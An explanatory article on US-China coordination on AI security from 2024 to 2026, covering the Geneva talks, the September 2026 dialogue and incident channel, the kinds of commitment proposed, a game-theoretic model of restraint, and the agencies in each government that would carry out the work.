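# Ongoing US-China coordination on AI security: its working parts, its institutions and its obstacles

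## How the two governments came to talk about AI

US-China coordination on AI security is the attempt by the two leading AI powers to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while they compete to build it. American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then held no official AI talks for more than two years. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start again. In September 2026 their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement has much substance so far. The AI commitments published in September run to about three sentences from each government.

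### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI security, in the broad sense that fits both countries' usage, means protection against serious harm from advanced AI. Such harm may come from misuse, theft, accident, military error or loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system. English speakers tend to distinguish "safety" (accidents and unintended behaviour) from "security" (attackers and spies), but Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Translators have to choose between the two English words, which can mislead readers. For example, an English version of a Chinese statement about AI's "security risks" may well cover what an American engineer would call safety.

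Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In Track 2 talks, scholars and other experts meet unofficially and can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. The Geneva meeting and the 2026 government talks belong to Track 1.

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The AI incident channel would be one. It could make either government less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, though it would not limit what either country builds.

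In fine-grained coordination, two governments keep adjusting specific policies one by one, such as which incidents call for a warning or which tests a model should go through before release. A treaty, by contrast, fixes a text once, usually after long negotiation. The argument for fine-grained coordination is speed, since a rule written around one year's models may miss the dangers of the next year's. But it only works while officials keep meeting, and they stopped meeting between 2024 and 2026.

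### Geneva, Lima and the gap

The first talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. In separate official summaries, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including chip controls. The delegations were also mismatched, as the United States sent security and technology officials while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regional department led China's team.

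They also differed over where rules for AI should come from. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre and standards that rested on "broad consensus". Washington was wary of the words "rules" and "standards" altogether, as Geopolitechs reads it. The Chinese position has not moved much since. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", in the account of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). (Xinhua is China's state news agency.)

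Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper that looks ahead to the 2026 dialogue, treats this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached up to then.

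Neither the Geneva talks nor the State Department post that had helped to lead them survived the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society. Trump's officials showed little interest in restarting the talks, and discussions with China that touched on AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has an interest in seeing such talks resume, but the dates confirm the length of the gap.

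### The restart, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Washington's public account came from two television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on between competitors, then said "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite on CNBC. He spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and he had in mind the recent jump in ability of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

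By July the two sides were planning talks for September, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described the talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The Chinese side described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to a Xinhua report that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the American side, the subject had thus moved from the national security officials of 2024 to the Treasury and its trade negotiators. Mark (2026), in *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper*,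 adds that Bessent spoke of a written framework and that Washington proposed an emergency hotline. Mark's post is a blog summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, and is not strong enough evidence to establish who first suggested the channel.

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump played down the prospect of new limits. Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) has the full remark, from Bloomberg). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi publicly urged safeguards at the White House that day to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

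### The two September texts

In September, the two governments published separate lists of results and issued no joint statement on AI. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on 26 September with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The wording on AI below follows the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

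| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

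An "SI incident" in the American wording and an "AI incident" in the Chinese text should mean the same thing. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a system well beyond human ability, however, so an official who wanted to could read the American wording narrowly. The White House also stated that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps to "AI".

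The difference between "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one matters more, because it changes what would count as keeping to the schedule. An October session would have satisfied the American text. The presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen in November might have too, and the South Korean agency Yonhap, writing in The Korea Times, took the phrase to mean that meeting. The Chinese text calls for something in November itself, and Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) uses "the next round", which sounds more like a separate meeting of officials. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That was most likely the AI part of the New York talks, which would make those talks the Dialogue's first session, though not under that name.

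The two texts have almost the same wording on incidents, and this is the most specific promise the governments have made each other on AI. But the quoted sentences don't define an incident, give a date by which the channel should open, or specify who would answer a warning and what that person should do next.

The Associated Press report *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but it noted a related commitment to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Durability and institutionalization are the right things to look for in contact on AI too, given how the Geneva channel ended.

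Days later, on 29 September, Trump said at a public event in Washington that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies and was not something to pursue (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The same day, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) carried a Chinese spokesperson's statement that Beijing was ready to keep talking. Trump's remark suggests a limit on what the American side would let the Dialogue become. It does not strictly contradict the September texts, because an exchange of views and a warning line oblige neither government to regulate anything.

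### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September wording on AI does not include testing, so this was an addition by the US alone. A week later the session was still to come, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*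 (2026)).

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over AI chips. Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI, about closer communication and coordination to guard against its security risks and keep it under human control. In the same readout, Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but there is no indication of whether it will cover AI.

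Much of the American account came through interviews. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted one that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese readout contains Xi's general line about human control but nothing about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that eight days after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

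It remains unconfirmed whether officials held the Dialogue's own session in November. Neither Xinhua's readout of 19 November nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions one. These omissions are weak evidence that it did not happen, since officials could have met later in the month, met quietly or announced the meeting only in Chinese. Washington may also regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November".

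At their May summit, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. It first met by video on 13 November, and Ng reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the date, the format and a working group to follow. So these governments do publicise working-level sessions when they want to. But the Board took six months to hold its first meeting. The two sides named the Dialogue only in late September, so by that standard it would not be unusually slow if its first full session slipped into the winter.

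Some coverage of Shenzhen went further and reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to Trump's 19 November interview with the American network NBC, in which he said "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and then "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and its article converts sums of money into yen, so the English quotation may have been translated into Japanese and back. The phrase appears in neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's account. It is best treated as a second-hand report of how Trump described the conversation. On the same day, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)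 reported.

The items on the record are not equally firm. The Dialogue is the firmest, because both governments have named it in writing and their officials have discussed AI at least once, in New York. The two governments' statements about the incident channel match, but there is no public sign that it is operating. As of September, they had agreed to sign a military memorandum but had not yet signed it. The exchange of testing methods is an American expectation, and the understanding on military decisions rests on Bessent's account of a private meeting. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not specify any action to carry out.

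Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, as the unfinished business for Miami, but not AI.

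## Parallel steps, reciprocal deals and conditional promises

The September texts commit the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but don't settle what else either might promise. People who advise on the Dialogue have proposed four kinds of commitment, which differ mainly in how far one side's conduct depends on the other's. Both governments have acknowledged in official documents that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. This table uses invented promises to show how each kind of commitment would deal with that danger.

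| Form | What a government might promise | If the other side does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | To test its own country's models for this ability, and tell the other side how it does so | The testing goes on, because it protects the country that does it |
| Red lines with crisis management | Never to let such a model reach a terrorist group, and to call at once if one does | The red line loses its force, though the phone may still be useful |
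| Reciprocal limits | To keep training runs below a certain size as long as the other does too | The limit lapses |
| If-then promise | If a model scores above a set level on a test, to hold it back until safeguards work | The promise stands or falls with its wording |

### Parallel action

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under this approach, each government should make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because that serves its own security. Talks help both sides do this work better and give each some idea of what the other is doing. A binding agreement would be useful but is not necessary.

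This approach is attractive because none of it requires trust. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take some danger "very seriously", but over the course of a dialogue it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. Knowing this helps predict what they might do, though they still may not act. Without any information, each government will probably assume that the other has given up on safety in order to win.

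MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take up a strict version of Sheehan's idea, in which neither side should adopt a test or safeguard only because the other has agreed to. They want technical staff from both governments to meet often and compare methods on a short list of risks, without bargaining.

For this to work, both governments must care about the risks for their own reasons. There is some evidence that China does. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's. Sheehan adds that China has required developers to register and test their models for several years. This requirement is weaker evidence than it looks,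 because the early rules were mostly meant to control online information.

Parallel action achieves only what each side is willing to do alone. A government may test for biological risks by itself but refuse to delay its best model by six months while its rival carries on. If the danger calls for such a delay, parallel action cannot secure it. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient" and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

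### Red lines and crisis management

MacCarthy and Schonander quote industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would set red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties. The red lines would state what neither side will do or tolerate, and the mechanism would be used when someone crosses one or seems to have. Asia Society, which builds on Triolo's work, expects one to two years of talks to produce a layered set of narrow arrangements rather than a single treaty.

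Crisis management requires very little restraint, which is why people who agree on little else support it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, as its precedent. It finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Even R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary that opposes any signed limit on AI, supports crisis channels and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

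Other arrangements between the two countries have worked less well. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Red lines have failed too. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A red line on "autonomous military escalation" would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to judge whether a machine or an officer had escalated.

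MacCarthy and Schonander would wait to set red lines until confidence has grown, and the two governments have in effect done so. In September they chose the incident channel and, CBS News reported, faster work on military crisis communications, but neither announced any red lines.

### Reciprocal limits

Reciprocal deals are the form closest to arms control, with each side accepting a constraint on what it builds because the other does too. A government that fears falling behind might slow down if its rival did, so such a deal could achieve what parallel steps can't. Kimmel describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that officials begin to discuss the pace of frontier development. In *America First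 Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner pitched Trump an "AI deal" with China as a way to build a legacy as a peacemaker.

Chris McGuire, a sceptic who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the most developed account of when such limits could work. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that no effective agreement is attainable now. In his view, China believes it can catch up and so will not accept anything that slows it. It also has no reason to fear punishment if it breaks its word, and nobody could verify that it was keeping it. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore overstate his position when they present him as wanting the Dialogue to aim for constraints on both countries' AI.

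McGuire would therefore change the conditions for a deal first, by widening the American lead in AI. McGuire estimates that the lead was about eight months in the spring of 2026 and that tighter chip controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. A China that far behind, and alarmed by what American models could do, might make concessions in return for even modest limits on those models. It would also expect the United States to catch any cheating. McGuire rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came before the first US-Soviet agreements of 1963, because that would be gambling on disaster.

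McGuire's own evidence poses a problem for this argument. By his account, China has refused substantive arms control for decades, even though it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States throughout that time. Kimmel takes the same history to show that China would rather race for nuclear parity than negotiate from behind, and thinks this is the better parallel for AI. A longer American lead might therefore make Beijing race harder. McGuire could answer that chip controls would leave China unable to race, whereas nothing stopped it from building warheads, but his argument would then depend heavily on how well the controls work.

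R Street objects to reciprocal limits regardless of how large an advantage a country has, because the side that keeps its word can end up worse off than if it had never signed. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage. After Japan pulled out in 1934, the other signatories were left with fleets planned around limits that Japan no longer observed. R Street also cites the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

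The cases are not equally damaging. Japan left openly, and by R Street's own account the treaty appeared to work for about a decade. The 1972 convention had no inspection system, so it shows what happens to a ban that nobody checks and is weaker evidence about one with monitoring. R Street argues that AI has nothing like tonnage to measure, and that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its ability. That is true of parameters, but Plan A would have governments declare computing power, which is physical equipment and easier to count.

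### If-then promises

In an if-then promise, a party commits in advance to a specific action if a model crosses a set threshold. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, mainly with companies and regulators in mind. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

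A conditional promise appeals to rivals because nobody has to slow down today. An official who thinks dangerous models are decades away can sign the same promise as one who expects them next year, because the first expects to give up nothing by signing. The two governments could therefore discuss what they would do if the risk came, without first settling how serious it is now.

The United States already has a similar arrangement at home. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified test of a model's hacking ability. According to Asia Society, a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order encourages its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This arrangement would be hard to adapt into a promise between governments because giving access is voluntary and the benchmark is secret, so Beijing could not tell when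 an American model had crossed the threshold.

The September incident channel can also be seen as an if-then promise, though its condition, an AI incident, is still undefined. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest another modest promise, to get in touch outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

Bigger if-then promises are easy to make but hard to keep, because they take effect only when a model crosses a danger threshold. That model is likely to be the most useful one its country has ever built, so its government will be strongly tempted to find that the test was flawed or that the score fell just short. This is easy to do when each side tests its own models. These promises therefore need more checking than they seem to when they are made, especially at the threshold.

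### Human control of military decisions

So far the two presidents' understandings on military AI have come closest to parallel action. A poll by Kimmel suggests why the first understanding was about nuclear weapons. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics better than even chances of real progress, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The sample was small and Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals, but the officials' caution is based on their experience of such talks.

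In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and stressed that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

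MacCarthy and Schonander regard the two presidents' commitment to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons as a parallel declaration and a model for what the Dialogue might produce. Each president made the commitment because he thought it wise, not in exchange for the other doing so. Their diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Bessent's account of Shenzhen is much broader and looser. In the Reuters report on AsiaOne, he describes the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military use of AI, even routing supply trucks. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major".

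The Chinese records of the two meetings also differ. *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), a Reuters report in Dawn, says China's summary of Lima repeated the nuclear point. Xinhua's readout of Shenzhen has only Xi's general line about human control, which could include weapons but could equally be about chatbots. American officials can therefore quote Beijing's own words back to it on nuclear weapons, but not yet on the Shenzhen understanding.

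"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Suppose a commander's software proposes forty targets. The commander might order the operation to begin and let the software choose among them, or approve the whole list after a few seconds on each target. Or the commander might have time to examine and question the evidence for each target, and be able to call off a strike after launch. The commander is involved in all three cases but has little control over who is hit in the first two.

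When the human takes part also matters. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* divides a military crisis that involves AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A rule about launching operations applies to initiation but does not obviously apply to the response, when a commander under attack has the least time to think and the strongest reason to let software fire back.

McGuire doubts that much can follow from Lima. On this view, nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. This seems right about the incentives. Neither president gave up anything he wanted by keeping AI away from the nuclear decision. In air defence or drone warfare, real human deliberation takes time, and the side that waits may lose. So the governments may well comply with the weakest reading of the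 Shenzhen understanding, but they seem unlikely to comply with a stronger one without more detailed talks.

Neither statement gives the other side anything to check. The published accounts do not list weapons or systems, specify who must approve what, or provide for inspections. Human approval depends on procedures and software inside closely guarded command systems, and an army could change them overnight. From outside, a missile that an officer chose to fire looks the same as one that a program fired. The statements may still help in a smaller way, because an American official could use the next session of the Dialogue to explain what "major" means in practice and ask for the Chinese definition in return.

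### When repeated cooperation holds

Parallel measures last without verification because each side wants them anyway, but reciprocal limits and if-then promises that require a serious sacrifice do not. Game theorists have long studied whether rivals can keep such promises, and usually conclude that they can if they deal with each other repeatedly and would gain less from cheating now than they would lose from the end of cooperation.

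In a simple version, each government chooses every month either to restrain its AI development or to race. Each gets a benefit of R a month if both restrain, and a lower benefit, P, if both race. A government that secretly races while the other restrains gets T a month, which is higher than R. The other side discovers the cheating after L months and races from then on. A benefit next month is worth d times the same benefit this month, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

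Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings T for L months and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Let R be 3, P be 1 and d be 0.95. If T is 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, and restraint holds as long as the other side would discover cheating within about 13 months. If T is 9, the right-hand side rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the limit falls to about 5 months. The table also includes an even larger temptation and more patient governments. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

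| Monthly gain from cheating (T) | Longest workable delay, d = 0.95 | Longest workable delay, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 months | 68 months |
| 9 | 5 months | 28 months |
| 21 | 2 months | 10 months |

As models grow more capable, a secret lead probably becomes more valuable, so T rises. Monitoring that was fast enough for one year's models may then be too slow for the next year's. This is one reason to prefer continuing coordination to a treaty with a fixed inspection schedule.

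The discount factor d reflects both impatience and the risk that the arrangement will collapse for unrelated reasons, because future benefits are worth less if they may never arrive. Even for perfectly patient governments, a 5% chance of collapse each month lowers d to 0.95 and gives an arrangement an expected life of 20 months. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not last that long. Regular meetings that continue after an election would therefore make promises easier to keep.

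The United States and China have different payoffs, although the formula treats them as equals, and the condition has to hold for both. Mutual restraint is worth less to a country that is behind, because it preserves the gap. If R is 2 for China and 3 for the United States, with T at 5 for both, American restraint can survive a delay of 13 months, but Chinese restraint can survive only 5 months. This example illustrates McGuire's point about a China that hopes to catch up.

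It also assumes that a cheater loses its lead once caught, but a government that raced in secret for a year might keep it. With T at 5 and d at 0.95, if that government goes on getting 2 a month after discovery instead of 1, the workable detection delay falls from 13 months to 7. If the lasting lead is worth 3 a month or more, which is at least as much as mutual restraint, cheating is the better choice however soon the other side finds out. Later punishment cannot deter a government that expects a permanent lead of that size, so monitoring would have to catch the attempt before it succeeded.

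Misread signals cause the opposite problem by leading honest governments to race. If neither side cheats, but each month brings a 5% chance that one wrongly concludes the other has cheated and responds by racing permanently, restraint will last 20 months on average. A gentler rule would help, such as asking for an explanation first, or racing for a few months and then trying restraint again, but it would also give a real cheater more time.

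Published models of AI races deal with some of these gaps. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The winner takes all, and a careless winner may cause a disaster. In their model, the danger grows with the hostility between the teams. It also grows when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. A comfortable lead lets the front-runner be careful. This gives some support to McGuire's wish for a wider American lead, provided that the leader uses the lead to improve safety.

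The model's result on information is about knowing who is ahead, so it does not directly count against Sheehan's proposal, which is mostly for the two countries to exchange information about safeguards. In practice, though, they will find it hard to share information about safeguards without also revealing something about who is ahead. A detailed account of how a laboratory tests for a dangerous ability can reveal how close its models are to having it.

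*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and colleagues, models how the length of an AI race changes behaviour. In the model, when one competitor can reach supremacy in a short time, those who ignore safety precautions tend to win, leaving everyone else worse off. When the race is long, stricter safety rules would harm society under some conditions, because the benefits of faster development outweigh the risk. Two governments could therefore agree about every danger in this section and still disagree about whether to restrain themselves, if one expected the race to last two more years and the other expected twenty.

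## Which government agencies would do the work

If the two governments agreed to test their AI models for biological risks and share their methods, some officials would have to run the tests, and others would have to judge what a bad result meant for national security and get a decision from top leaders. In both countries these officials work in different agencies, some of which compete for control of AI policy.

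In its roadmap for the Dialogue, Asia Society's Center for China Analysis divides the work into five functions. The table below uses these functions and adds American changes up to November 2026.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation: finding out what a model can do | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | No dedicated government evaluator; state-backed laboratories and institutes do some testing |
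| National-security review: judging whether that ability is a threat | National Security Agency (NSA); National Cyber Director; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; the military; Cyberspace Administration |
| Industrial policy: weighing the effects on companies and growth | Commerce Department; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission); industry ministry; science ministry |
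| Diplomacy: dealing with the other government | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry; Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Political authorisation: giving the final yes | President Trump and his chief of staff; the new Super Intelligence Force, whose powers are unclear | Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body |

### Who does what in Washington

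CAISI is a small unit inside the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. Asia Society considers it the largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but the agreements are voluntary. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release.

The Energy Department has narrower expertise, in nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains America's nuclear warheads. Since April 2024, the agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic also built filters to catch dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers.

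The security agencies have more power. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has tried to make his White House office the lead agency for frontier models. Asia Society thinks the office is a poor fit because it coordinates network defence, and the dangers of frontier models go well beyond hacking.

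The Treasury handles the diplomacy because the Dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, which Bessent leads. He concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the September summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He has since spoken publicly about other departments' subjects. On 10 November he announced that the two sides expected to exchange testing methods, which is CAISI's area (ChinaTechNews). Ten days later he described the understanding on military decisions, which is the Pentagon's area (AsiaOne).

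Bessent's access to the president is an advantage. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate every agency that wants to take part. The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability could handle military questions, but it is less obviously suited to talks about when a company may release a commercial product.

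### Who does what in Beijing

Responsibility is just as scattered in China. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online information, algorithms and data. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the science ministry funds research, and the planning commission steers investment in data centres and chips. The Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The military has its own science and technology commission, whose local teams look for useful commercial inventions.

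The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct any of these bodies. The Commerce Ministry has more leverage through export controls, though the planning commission can take over a sensitive case. So an American negotiator who won a promise from either ministry couldn't be sure that the army or the security services knew about it.

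He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, is better placed than a diplomat because he oversees finance and trade talks with the United States, and people from his network hold influence in the planning commission. Another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, is responsible for internet security and sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. According to Asia Society, Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios and has not put anyone in charge of all AI policy. If so, only Xi can settle a disagreement that involves more than one portfolio.

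### The expertise-authority gap

In both capitals, the people who decide what to do about AI models are not the people who can test them, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". If Chinese scientists described a test that had caught a model helping to design a virus, CAISI's staff could judge the test but could not promise an American response. Bessent could take a proposed response to the president but would have to ask someone else about the test. Asia Society's paper predicts that in these conditions a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

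Mistrust and competition remain the basic obstacles, but the gap is meant to explain why cooperation may stall even when both leaders want it.

Some separation between those who test and those who decide is normal. Ministers approve vaccines and bridges that they could not test themselves. It becomes a problem when nobody has settled who decides, or when test results have no set route to that person. According to Asia Society, the United States has this problem, since no agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model's abilities should trigger a review.

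The paper, however, overstates the government's lack of power. It describes the authority to evaluate and release frontier models as "basically non-existent", but it also reports that the government used export-control law in June 2026 against Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether, and the government later lifted the controls on that model. Washington can therefore halt a release, but it has to use a law written for a different purpose and has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so.

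### What went wrong in Geneva

The Geneva talks of May 2024 are the only full test so far, and accounts of the American team conflict. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. As a result, they argue, the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Asia Society describes the same American team as generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

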